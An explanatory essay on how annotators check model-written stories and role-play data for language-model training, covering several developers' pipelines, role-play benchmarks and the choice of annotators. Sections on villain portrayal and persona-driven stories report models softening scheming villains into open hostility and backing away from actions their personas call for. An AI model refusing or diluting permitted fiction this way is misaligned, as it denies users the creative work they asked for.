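# Human verification of model-written creative writing and role-play data, and its limits

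## What human verification of model-written text is and where it enters training

In human verification, a person reads text that a model wrote and accepts, rejects or corrects it before it enters the data on which developers train language models. These readers are annotators, whom a developer or contractor pays to read, label, score, correct or approve text. Developers rely on them most for stories, role-play (conversation in which the model plays a character) and ordinary chat, because no program can determine whether a short story is right. A person, or a second model in place of one, has to read the stories to keep bad ones out of the data.

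### How a chat model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or hold a conversation, so developers usually add two further stages of training.

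Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The developer assembles prompts, pairs each with an example response, and trains the model to imitate the responses. At each token in a response, training adjusts the model to make that token more likely. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on one of its earlier models, includes an example in which an annotator wrote both the request and the reply, a rhyming poem to help someone memorise the first ten elements of the periodic table.

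Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model further. The model produces its own responses, each response receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more frequent. The score can come from a fixed rule or from a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score responses.

Verification matters most in SFT, because SFT treats every example as a good one. In reinforcement learning, a clumsy story does little harm if its reward is low, but in SFT the model learns to imitate it, including its clichés. In the supplement to their 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge the general risk that errors and inconsistencies in the examples can carry over into the model's behaviour.

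### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

In some subjects, a program checks the model's answers. For the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that followed V3, DeepSeek collected 26,000 mathematics questions with known answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the reference and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Another 17,000 items were competition programming problems, where the model's code has to pass a set of hidden tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it considered their correctness difficult to determine. A task is non-verifiable if neither a program nor an answer key can settle whether a response is right, and fiction is one of the clearest examples.

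The same tests can filter SFT data through rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to one prompt and the developer keeps only those that pass. The DeepSeek-R1 supplement reports that this yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. The filter relied partly on a model's judgment, since DeepSeek-V3 compared responses to some questions with the reference answers. The developers also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The correctness checks still depended on known answers, which stories do not have.

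A program can check some features of role-play. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a reward for game characters that consists entirely of rules. A reply earns 1 if it marks actions and speech in the required format, its spoken part is 1 to 100 characters long, and none of its sentences overlaps too heavily with one the character has already spoken. Otherwise it earns 0. The developers chose these faults for reinforcement learning because a program can detect most of them, and in their tests the rules reduced overlong and repetitive replies.

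The rules miss nearly everything a reader would care about. The score does not measure whether a knight talks like a knight or remembers that his brother died two scenes ago. The repetition rule also ignores sentences shorter than five characters, so a character who answered "Fine." at every turn would apparently receive full reward for the whole conversation.

### How DeepSeek checked its writing and role-play data

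DeepSeek used both kinds of filtering on its SFT data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a set of 1.5 million examples, which the company built by different methods depending on the subject.

For mathematics, competition programming and logic puzzles, DeepSeek began with responses from an internal version of R1, which were accurate but long-winded and badly formatted. To combine R1's accuracy with a tidier style, the company trained an expert model for each domain, using SFT followed by several hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The expert models then generated candidate responses, and DeepSeek used rejection sampling to select the final set.

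DeepSeek describes its creative writing, role-play and simple question-answering data in one sentence. Its previous model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the responses, and the company enlisted human annotators "to verify the accuracy and correctness of the data".

That phrase works well enough for simple question-answering, where an annotator can look up whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it is much harder to interpret for a ghost story. It might mean that the story follows the prompt, that it contains no factual errors, that the grammar is sound, or merely that nothing in it struck the reader as odd. The report does not define the phrase or specify whether annotators could repair a faulty text or only discard it. It also does not divide the 1.5 million examples between reasoning and everything else, so an outsider cannot tell how many texts the annotators had to check.

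For DeepSeek-R1, the company followed the V3 procedure and reused parts of the V3 dataset for writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. It also added software engineering data, for a total of about 200,000 samples that it classed as unrelated to reasoning. Because R1 produces a thinking trace, a passage of visible deliberation before the answer, the developers prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write one for certain tasks, but not for greetings like "hello". According to the DeepSeek-R1 supplement, annotators then "meticulously verify the accuracy of the outputs".

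The scope of this second check is also unclear, because "outputs" could mean the traces, the final answers or both. Nor is it clear whether DeepSeek kept the original V3 answers with the new traces or had the model write new answers. If the answers were new, the earlier check on the V3 data did not cover them.

Unlike V3, the supplement includes a statistical breakdown of the finished set. Of 804,745 samples, 177,812 fall under the heading "General", which includes creative writing, role-play and open-ended questions. They average 1.1 rounds of conversation and 1,419.8 tokens, or roughly 250 million tokens in total. (The gap between 177,812 and 200,000 presumably reflects the software items, which would be counted under code.) The number of general samples that are stories or role-play is not public. Given the average of 1.1 rounds, the great majority of samples must consist of a single request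 and a single reply, and DeepSeek concedes that this may limit the model in longer conversations. This is a serious restriction for role-play, because a character has little chance to contradict itself in one reply.

One sample from the writing data is public. The user asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". In the thinking trace, the model proposes an underwater setting, considers two rhyme schemes and plans a twist. It then writes two rhyming stanzas about divers who expect treasure and find something else, ending on the required words. An annotator checking for accuracy would correctly pass the poem. A more demanding reader might notice that the first stanza also ends with "all along", which uses the rhyme four lines early and weakens the surprise. The phrase "accuracy and correctness" doesn't make clear whether the annotator should count this as an error.

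Neither document gives the number of annotators, their training, their instructions, or the share of items they read. Neither reports a rejection rate or how often two annotators who read the same item reached the same verdict. These omissions do not show that the work was poor, but the published description would be the same whether the check rejected a third of the drafts or none. DeepSeek was more open about its instructions to models. The R1 supplement reproduces in full the prompts that told them how to compare two responses and how to grade an answer against a reference.

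DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. A fault that the annotators missed could therefore affect all six models as well as R1.

### Why models draft and people check

Annotators used to write many of the examples themselves. For *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers found that much of the third-party instruction data lacked diversity and quality, so they set aside millions of those examples and had annotators write new ones, stopping at 27,540. They then compared the human responses in 180 examples with samples from the fine-tuned model and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. They concluded that annotators' time was better spent choosing between two model responses than writing new ones, and Meta went on to collect more than 1.4 million such comparisons.

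This decision was reasonable, but the evidence for it was fairly thin. The sample was small, the developers judged it themselves, and the account doesn't break down results by type of task, so it doesn't show whether the finding applies to poems as well as recipes. The model had also just learned from those annotators' writing, so some resemblance was likely. Comparison also can't replace verification, because an annotator can prefer one story to another without judging either fit to imitate.

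*Command A* (2025), from Cohere, a company that sells models to businesses, describes a procedure that gets more training data from each reading. The model writes two replies to a prompt, and an annotator rates both. If the ratings differ and the better reply falls short of the top mark, the annotator rewrites the better reply. The rewrite becomes an SFT example, and the ratings also yield preference pairs, in which two responses to one prompt are labelled to show which is better. The rule misses cases where both replies are equally weak, because a tie does not trigger a rewrite.

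Cohere has described its use of model-written drafts, though its data are mostly business-oriented and contain nothing specific about fiction. For difficult tasks in its multilingual data, the company had people correct model drafts, which helped it produce more data, and also write examples by hand, which it associated with quality. It also found that the best of several model responses could match or beat the human-written reference answers in many multilingual datasets. The obvious reason to use model drafts is speed, since a person can read a page far faster than write one. But even without time pressure, paying the available annotators to write makes little sense if the drafts are already as good as what they would produce.

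People and a model can also share the rewriting before people verify the result, as DeepSeek did for the small set of reasoning examples used at the start of R1's training. Annotators rewrote some of the model's raw reasoning in a natural conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same style, and a second round of human verification followed.

The argument for model drafting is weaker in creative work, and one developer has partly returned to human writing. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes bringing responses by human experts back into the reinforcement learning stage as examples of style and quality. The developers had observed that optimising on model-written text alone tends to produce recognisable habits, often verbose and formulaic ones. An annotator who can only accept or reject drafts cannot add what all the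 drafts lack, so competent but generic stories pass and the next model learns to write like them.

### What later reports disclose

The *GLM-5* report also gives more detail than DeepSeek does about how role-play data was checked. Its developers judged the SFT material on instruction following, linguistic expressiveness, creativity, logical coherence and consistency over long dialogues, and applied "both automatic and human filtering". These criteria at least fit role-play, unlike "accuracy and correctness". But the report does not specify which criteria were checked by people and which by software, and it gives no figures for annotators or rejections.

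Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) is vaguer. Earlier models and in-house expert models drafted candidate responses, which "LLMs or human-based judges" then evaluated for quality and filtered, in a process the report calls automated. It is unclear from this how much text people saw. People were even less directly involved in the reinforcement learning stage for creative writing, where the model ranked its own outputs in pairs against written criteria, some of which the company's data team had drafted.

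Kuaishou's account of its role-play data mentions no human reader. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, using 50 character prompts, and a smaller model played the users. An automatic filter then compared each item in the character's profile with the character's replies and deleted any item that no reply reflected. The filter therefore changes the profile to fit the dialogue. If the profile makes a character afraid of water and the dialogue never shows it, the filter removes the fear from the profile and leaves the dialogue as it is. The filter raised the larger model's score for character consistency from 89.2 to 90.9 out of 100, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.4 over five runs, and the smaller model's from 86.5 to 86.8. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* presents this as confirmation that the filter works, but differences of that size could easily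 be noise.

Smaller research projects show that fuller disclosure is feasible. *HAMLET* (2025), a system for staging interactive drama with language models, reports using five annotators, each with at least a year's professional experience in a field such as creative writing or drama, and includes the instructions they were given. *Speech-DRAME* (2025), a benchmark for spoken role-play, provides separate guidelines for rejecting an item and for rating it. Reporting on five people is easier than reporting on a large contracted workforce, but DeepSeek and Zhipu could each give a headcount and a set of instructions within a page.

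Annotators' judgments can be lost before they reach the training data, even when the check is well documented. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a study of reward models, three annotators independently assessed each pair of creative-writing responses, using instructions that are again public. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, then merged their comments into one set, removing vague remarks and resolving conflicts. If two annotators admired an ending and the third thought it sentimental, the merged comments may record only one view, chosen by the model rather than a person.

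## Deciding what an annotator can check in a story or a role-play reply

For a story or a role-play reply, a developer can replace DeepSeek's "accuracy and correctness" with six narrower questions. Does the text follow the explicit constraints in the prompt? Does it contradict itself? Does it fit the canon (the facts established by the source work or setting) and the persona (the character's traits, knowledge and manner of speech)? Are its claims about the real world true? Does the developer's content policy allow it? Is it good?

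Suppose a model plays Elizabeth Bennet, the heroine of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, at the Netherfield ball. The user plays her friend Charlotte Lucas, who asks what she thinks of two men: the proud Mr Darcy, and Mr Wickham, a charming officer who has stayed away. The prompt limits the reply to 50 words. The model writes:

> "I have not danced with Mr Darcy tonight, Charlotte, and I do not mean to. He is a proud man, and Mr Wickham stays away to avoid him. I know that Mr Wickham tried to elope with Miss Darcy last summer, for her fortune. Still, he is very agreeable company. Mr Darcy hardly spoke during our dance just now."

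The reply is 59 words long. Elizabeth denies having danced with Darcy and then complains about the dance. She also knows that Wickham tried to elope with Darcy's young sister Georgiana, which in the novel she learns only months later, in a letter from Darcy. An annotator could easily miss this last error, because the attempted elopement does happen in the novel and would be in any full plot summary.

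Someone might correct all three faults and arrive at this:

> "Mr Darcy is a proud man, Charlotte, and I did not enjoy dancing with him. He hardly spoke. Mr Wickham is not here tonight, and I am sorry for it, because he is very agreeable company."

Nothing in it is wrong, but few readers would want a model to learn from it.

The six questions differ in what annotators need in front of them and in how far careful people will agree.

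| Question | What the annotator needs | Will careful people agree? | Elizabeth's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it obey the prompt? | The prompt | Almost always, if the constraint is precise | 59 words against a limit of 50 |
| Does it contradict itself? | The whole text | Usually, once someone has pointed out the conflict | She has and has not danced with Darcy |
| Does it fit canon and persona? | The source work or character description, and the point the story has reached | Usually on facts and knowledge, much less on personality | She knows about the elopement |
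| Are its real-world claims true? | Reference works | Usually, if they know which claims the author meant to be real | No fault |
| Does the content policy allow it? | The written policy | Only as far as the policy covers the case | Georgiana's age might matter |
| Is it good? | Experience as a reader | Often not | The corrected reply is flat |

### What is true in a story

In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), the philosopher David Lewis proposed an account of what makes a statement true in a story. He began with the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. No story settles everything, so there are many such worlds. Lewis narrowed them to the ones that otherwise differ least from our own world or, in a second version of the theory, from the world as the author's community generally believed it to be. A statement is true in the story if it holds in those worlds. For example,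 Austen doesn't need to tell readers that Hertfordshire, where the Bennets live, is inland. On Lewis's account, this is true in the novel because nothing in the plot requires moving the county to the coast.

Text based on an existing work is accurate if it doesn't contradict that work, and the model can invent details the work leaves open. Pride and Prejudice doesn't say what Elizabeth ate before the ball, so a model can give her cold ham, but giving her a brother would be an error because the plot depends on the Bennets having no son to inherit the estate. In a wholly new story nearly everything is open, so the annotator can only check whether the text follows the prompt, is consistent with itself and is right about anything it takes from the real world.

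Annotators can look up facts that a story or role-play reply takes from the real world. If Elizabeth Bennet praises the sea air of Hertfordshire, a map will show that the county has no coast. A story that puts the Battle of Waterloo in 1812 instead of 1815 is harder to judge, because the date could be a mistake or the premise of an alternate history, and only the prompt can show which.

Whether a line is true in the story still doesn't determine whether a character should say it. Early in the novel, Wickham lies to Elizabeth that Darcy cheated him out of a promised post as a clergyman, and a model playing Wickham should tell that lie. A model playing Elizabeth at the ball should not make her remark about the elopement, even though it is true in the novel, because the elopement hasn't happened yet.

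### Constraints and contradictions

A program can check a word limit. People are more useful for constraints such as "keep it brief" or "write in Austen's manner", but the developer has to define these or accept that annotators' verdicts will vary.

*Low-Shot Learning for Fictional Claim Verification* (2023) defines contradictions in logical terms. A story X made up of sentences X₁ to Xₙ contains a continuity error if, for some sentence Xᵢ, the remaining sentences entail that Xᵢ is false: X \ Xᵢ ⊨ ¬Xᵢ. Elizabeth's opening denial and her last sentence, which describes the dance, both meet this definition because each rules out the other. The definition therefore locates the conflict but doesn't identify which sentence is wrong. To correct the reply, the annotator needs the novel, in which the two do dance.

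The same work contrasts continuity errors with unresolved storylines, which it measures as m/(n + m), where n is the number of sentences in the story and m is the number it would still need. It describes this measure as less well defined. One annotator might judge that an 80-sentence story needs another 20 sentences, making it 20% incomplete, while another might admire the open ending.

Annotators also have to find a contradiction before they can agree about it, and in a long text that takes close reading. For *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), a study of plot holes, at least three annotators read each of about 350 stories to verify the output of the researchers' story generator. The researchers then gave nine English majors the same detection task as the models and offered a bonus for accuracy above 70%, which suggests they did not assume everyone would reach that level. They also distinguish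 harmless plot holes from ones that a reader cannot explain away. Annotation guidelines need a similar distinction, or one annotator will reject a good story over a harmless error and another will accept it.

Some apparent contradictions are deliberate. *HAMLET*, which presents a drama system, evaluates a whole performance at once because a line that seems odd by itself may set up a later twist. Elizabeth, for example, might go on to explain that standing opposite a silent man does not count as dancing with him. An annotator who sees only one reply would have to guess whether that joke was coming.

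### What the character could know

*FURINA* (2025), a role-play benchmark, separates two sources of factual error. The model can misrepresent what it learned in pretraining about an established character, or depart from the context in the prompt when playing an invented one. An annotator checking an invented innkeeper should need only the character description and the conversation so far. To check Elizabeth, the annotator needs the novel or a very good memory of it, and must know how far the story has got.

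*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is an early large test of this last requirement. It fixes 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, at particular moments in their stories and contains 10,895 interview questions for them. Some questions concern the future, such as asking first-year Harry about his wife. Others concern events the character witnessed or missed, or general knowledge of the past. Some of these have a false premise, such as asking Harry how he came to join Slytherin.

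The main comparison used a sample of 600 questions. When told simply not to reveal later events, GPT-4o gave answers consistent with the character's history on 90% of questions about events the character witnessed, 74% about events the character missed and only 46% about future events. No standard prompting method got any of the four models above 51% on future questions. The researchers then had GPT-4o work out separately when the event happened and whether the character was there, which raised its figure to 94.5%.

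A rule against future events would not catch Elizabeth's slip, because Wickham attempted the elopement in the summer before the ball, though she learns of it only afterwards. *Staying In Character* (2026) uses a better criterion in its benchmark of 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. A character can know a fact only if it was accessible to them by that point in the story. The character should recall the answer in 2,442 of the questions and decline to give one in the other 1,944. An annotator can apply the same test by asking how Elizabeth could have found out by the night of the ball.

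A role-play reply can be factually correct and still be wrong for the character. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models playing 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions on modern concepts and on people or things from outside the character's world. In one run, the model said whether its character knew of the thing at all. In another, it was asked a factual question about the same thing, with four tempting answers and an option to decline. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit in 86.9% of cases but declined to answer in only 45.2%. In 50.3% of cases it recognised the limit in one run and overstepped it in the other, compared with 72.1% for GPT-4o and 33.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tempting answers may have led models to overstep more often than they would in free conversation. Many of the answers that broke character were factually correct, so an annotator who checked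 only the facts would have approved them.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether models reveal facts that are in their prompt but hidden from the character they play. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics mention, in Spanish, a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that hides a different fact. To remove lucky guesses, Zhang took the share of replies that named the scene's own hidden fact and subtracted the share that named the twin's. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 66.7 percentage points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72.2 for speech the character could not hear. When asked out of character, most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived.

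Five of the six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, with GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 at or below 1 point. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 26.0 points when the prompt listed only the languages the character knew. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information, so a developer should test the drafting model with the exact prompts that will produce the data.

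Giving the model only what the character could observe stopped the leak. Where that is possible, it is surely cheaper than paying people to find the errors afterwards. It would not have helped with Elizabeth, though, because the model learned about the elopement in pretraining, and editing the prompt cannot remove that knowledge.

Checking a reply takes little judgment when annotators know which fact to look for. Zhang had two people label separate samples of replies, showing them only the reply and the two candidate facts. Their labels matched a rule-based scorer's on 773 of the 782 replies they could decide. Ahn and colleagues found that automatic judges were also more accurate when given a note of what the character knew. A developer could give annotators a similar page on what Elizabeth knows by the night of the ball, which most of them would need, though an Austen scholar might not.

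### Personality and drift

Annotators agree much less about a character's personality than about what the character should know. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of model-played characters in simulated stories, compared independent judgements by three of its authors. They checked 100 verdicts on whether a character had used knowledge that belonged to someone else and were unanimous on 90, with an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored only 0.44 when judging whether each of 300 interview answers violated the character's persona at all. Those answers were deliberately chosen to include many poor ones, which are more open to dispute, but the gap is still large. An annotator who is asked "is this in character?" therefore has to answer an easy question about knowledge and a hard one about temperament at the same time.

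Combining them can also reward the wrong reply. In *TimeChara*, the automatic judge gave GPT-4o 6.26 out of 7 for personality under the plain prompt, and 6.02 under the method that nearly stopped it from revealing events in a character's future. Ahn and colleagues observed that the judge seemed to give higher scores to characters who disclosed things freely than to those who said they did not know. People could easily share this bias, since an Elizabeth who reveals a scandal is more entertaining than one who has heard nothing.

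In a long conversation, a character can change so gradually that no reply differs enough from the one before it to be rejected. Suppose Elizabeth grows slightly warmer towards Darcy each time she speaks. Thirty replies later she is apologising for having misjudged him, though it is still the night of the ball and nothing has happened to change her mind. *Speech-DRAME* cites Shin and colleagues (2025), who found that a single score for a long text can hide this kind of drift. The annotator needs the whole conversation, and probably an instruction to compare the last few replies with the character description.

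### Villains, dilemmas and the content policy

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Georgiana Darcy is fifteen when Wickham tries to elope with her. A content policy that forbids romantic material about minors might still allow a character to mention the episode with disapproval. If the policy doesn't cover such mentions, two careful annotators can reach opposite verdicts. The form also needs a separate question about policy, because how well a reply plays a villain doesn't determine whether it is acceptable.

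Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models play bad characters less faithfully than good ones. They used 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. An automatic judge listed each lapse from the character's traits and graded its severity from 1 to 5. The score was then

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

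where D is the sum of the severity grades, Dₘ is the highest single grade and T is the number of turns the character spoke. Averaged over the models, the score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came where characters became selfish, before they became malicious.

One scene called for two scheming rulers to probe each other for weaknesses, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. Yi and colleagues attribute such failures to safety training, which teaches models to avoid deceit and manipulation. The heavy penalties for "hypocritical" and "deceitful" villains fit that explanation, but they did not compare the same model before and after safety training, and schemers may be harder to write than heroes. No people scored the replies. The scoring formula is also odd,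 because a character that loses 3 points for one lapse of the worst grade can make them up by speaking for 20 turns.

Even so, the shouting match is a useful warning for guideline writers. A Wickham who openly sneers at Elizabeth is much less like Austen's character without being any kinder. If annotators mark down deceit because they dislike it, they will reject the replies that portray him best, and a model trained on the remaining replies will learn to make him sneer openly.

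Some prompts put the role in direct conflict with ordinary ethics. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, generated 23,871 such dilemmas from 7,957 pairs of role and scenario, with volunteers checking that the values really clashed. In one scenario, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. The model makes a choice and explains it. An automatic judge then classifies the response as following the role outright (RF), weighing both sides and choosing the role (RC), weighing both and choosing ethics (AC), or following ethics outright (AF). The proportion that favours the role is

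DBR = (RF + RC) / (RF + RC + AC + AF).

Across 17 models, this ranged from about 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1, and it barely changed between easy and hard dilemmas.

Lai and colleagues conclude too quickly that the low figures show a failure to stay in role. GPT-4o wrote the role's values specifically to oppose the ethical ones, but the values of real roles don't always conflict with ethics. A compliance officer who reports a compliance problem, for example, is doing the job. Two annotators could reasonably disagree about which choice is in character, so the developer has to decide in advance which duty takes priority. That decision is likely to affect the finished model. When the researchers fine-tuned two small models on data from these dilemmas, the models sided with the role more often in all eight role categories, while their scores on general tests mostly changed little.

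### Faultless but flat

The corrected version of Elizabeth's reply passes every check except the last. If the character description mentions her playful wit, an annotator can also reject the reply as out of character. Without that detail, the objection is a matter of taste, and another careful reader may find the plain reply acceptable.

*ANIMASK* suggests how flatness can build up from choices that each look right. Zhang and colleagues stopped 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts 50% to 70% of the way through and had one of six models play all the main characters from there. Other models ran the world around them, and the researchers compared the results with the author's own continuation. To separate the model's contribution from the character's, they returned to each consequential decision, removed the character description, and had the same model act again. They kept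 the character's name, location, factual memories and the story so far.

A judge model, which the researchers had compared with human verdicts, placed each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press on, oppose openly, or cross a line by means such as force or deception. It also named the steps that the persona supported, without seeing what the character had done. Let I be that set of steps, y the step the character took, and y⁰ the step the model took without the persona. Two quantities follow:

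- adherence = Pr(y ∈ I), how often the character acted within its persona;
- efficacy = Pr(y ∈ I and y⁰ ≠ y), how often it did so and the model would otherwise have acted differently.

Over 2,824 decisions, adherence was between 80% and 86% depending on the model, but efficacy was only 7% to 18%. The characters usually stayed in role by doing what the model would have done anyway. The true effect of the persona is probably somewhat larger than the efficacy figures, because the persona had already influenced the earlier part of each story.

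The characters remembered their personas, averaging between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits in interviews during the story. One character's persona put her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this in every interview. But when a decision called for force, she backed away, as the model also did without her persona. Across all six models, characters did less than their personas called for in about 20% of the cases where the persona called for crossing a line, compared with 3% or less where it called for pressing on or something milder.

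The stories then tended to stall. The central conflict was settled or nearly settled by the end in 39 of the 40 originals, but in only 44 of the 240 replays. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since 102 replays ran out of rounds or time while the story was still moving, and the models running the world may also have made the replays more cautious. But another 118 ended in a standstill, where the characters kept their goals and avoided any irreversible step.

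An annotator reading one reply can't see any of this. Elizabeth's corrected answer fits her persona, but the model might have written much the same for any polite young woman at a ball. A developer could find out by generating a second reply without the character description and asking annotators which of the two is Elizabeth's. If they can't tell, the reply may be free of errors, but the next model will learn very little from it about playing her.

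## Choosing the annotators

A developer who hires one kind of annotator for all six questions will overpay for some answers and get poor answers to others. Almost anyone can count the words in Elizabeth Bennet's reply, but a novelist and a commuter reading on a phone may well disagree about whether the corrected version is good enough to imitate.

Developers can hire from roughly five groups. Crowd workers take short paid tasks through an online platform and may work on the project only once. Ordinary readers often come through the same platforms, but the developer wants their own reaction to a story and gives them few rules to apply. Trained generalists do not work in a literary profession; the developer teaches them its guidelines, tests them and keeps them for weeks or months. The other two groups are professional writers and editors, and fans who know a particular canon well.

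| Annotators | What they can judge | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Precise constraints in the prompt; claims they can look up | Cheap, and hundreds can start within a day | Little time per item, and usually no knowledge of the source work |
| Ordinary readers | Whether they enjoyed the text and could follow it | They resemble the people who will read the model's stories | They may reward easy prose, and many can't say what went wrong |
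| Trained generalists | Constraints, contradictions, content policy, much short fiction | They can apply the same guidelines across a large set | Training takes time, and they may absorb the developer's taste along with its rules |
| Professional writers and editors | Voice, structure, cliché | They can name a fault and repair it | Expensive and slow to recruit, with tastes that may differ from the audience's |
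| Fans | Canon, persona, what a character could know | They spot errors without looking anything up | They cover only the works they know |

One weakness of fans as annotators is that they know too much. A devoted reader of Austen might approve Elizabeth's remark about the elopement because it is true, even though she could not yet know about it. Fans also remember things the author never wrote. Many recall Mr Darcy swimming in the lake at Pemberley, a scene from the 1995 television series. A short entrance test would help if it covered what a character knows at a given point in the book, since a general plot quiz would not catch either mistake.

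### The case for experts

In "Social Psychology of Creativity" (1982), the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed counting a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers, working independently, agree that it is. Appropriate observers are people familiar with the field, such as poets judging a poem.

The resulting procedure, the Consensual Assessment Technique, has a few strict conditions. The judges must have experience in the field, though they need not be famous. They work alone, and the researcher neither trains them nor tells them what creativity means. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether they are distinguishing creativity from neatness. Each judge sees the pieces in a different random order and rates them against one another rather than against an outside standard. If the ratings agree well enough, their average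 is the score.

The argument for relying on expert judgment is that editors and prize juries already decide which stories get published and honoured, and nobody has found a formula that could replace them. But experts can agree for bad reasons. For example, ten graduates of one writing programme may all dislike adverbs because the same teacher taught them to.

The judges rate pieces only against one another, which is a problem when checking training data, because even their favourite of 50 model-written ghost stories may not be worth imitating. Mixing in some published ghost stories, with the authorship hidden, would give the panel a standard for comparison. The ban on definitions also conflicts with the written guidelines that developers usually want annotators to follow. It would be sensible to drop the ban for constraints and content policy but keep it for quality, where the developer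 is paying for the expert's own standards.

Experts are expensive, and *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer, Cole and Sexton, 2008) tested whether cheaper judges could replace them. In the study, 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the creativity of 205 poems. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.22, which means they shared about 5% of their variation. The non-experts were also much less consistent with one another than the experts were.

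Short stories gave a different result. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009), Kaufman, Baer and Cole found a correlation of 0.71 between novices' and experts' ratings of student fiction, so the two sets shared about half their variation. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues added people with some experience of a field but no standing in it, whom they called quasi-experts. These people seemed to be suitable judges of short stories, but the results for mousetrap designs were mixed.

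This is some evidence for using trained generalists on fiction and against using them on poems. But student stories vary a great deal in quality, and it takes little expertise to tell a good one from a very bad one. Drafts from a capable model are all grammatical and mostly coherent, so the differences between them are smaller, and novices and experts would probably agree about them less often than they did about the student stories.

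### The case for readers

On one view, readers are the proper judges of quality, whatever they cost to hire, because the purpose of the text is to please them. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story will never show it to an editor. A parent who wants a bedtime story about a digger can tell whether it held a four-year-old's attention, and a prize-winning novelist has no special authority on that point. If the child asks for the story again, the parent has got what they wanted, even if the novelist finds it predictable.

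Amabile's definition partly allows for this position, because it requires familiarity with the field, and someone who has read 300 romance novels is familiar with romance. Such a person may judge a romance better than a poet with a doctorate would.

The right readers are hard to find. Platform workers are not a representative sample of a model's users, and those users want different things from one another. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. An average of all their preferences may not match those of any particular user. A developer who wants readers to judge horror stories should therefore recruit people who read horror and ask them whether they would have kept reading.

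Readers also judge the story in front of them, whereas the developer is choosing what a model will learn. A reader can reasonably enjoy a twist that appears in a thousand other drafts. (What such preferences do to variety across a whole dataset is a separate problem.)

### How far the verdict depends on who reads

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers and ordinary readers to judge the same prose. English literature doctoral students chose 50 authors, including Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Roxane Gay. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing then wrote passages of up to 450 words imitating those authors, as did ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Judges saw a human passage and a model passage without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style and the one that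 was better written.

The readers were 28 experts and 131 lay people. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a later paper on the experiment, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked from instructions and examples in a prompt. The first paper describes the lay readers' results as mixed, while the later one concludes that they preferred the models. A developer who let the experts decide which passages to keep would have lost most of the models' work, but would have kept a good deal of it by relying on the lay readers.

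Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and the experts reversed their preference, choosing the model's passage 62% of the time. An odds ratio above 1 favours the model, and the ratio was 8.16 for imitating the author's style but 1.87 for writing quality. The researchers attribute the reversal largely to the disappearance of recognisable signs of machine writing, such as a high density of clichés.

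So the experts objected to particular faults rather than to model prose itself, and they stopped objecting when most of those faults were gone. A developer who prompts an ordinary chat model for drafts is in the first situation, where the choice of annotator matters most. However, these were short imitations of famous authors, and the gap might be narrower for a complete story in no particular style, or for a role-play reply.

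When the expert writers learned that they had preferred the model's prose, many began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for the quality of the result. That is a respectable view of literature, but the developer needs annotators to judge the text itself, and an annotator who applies this view will reject model-written text because of where it came from.

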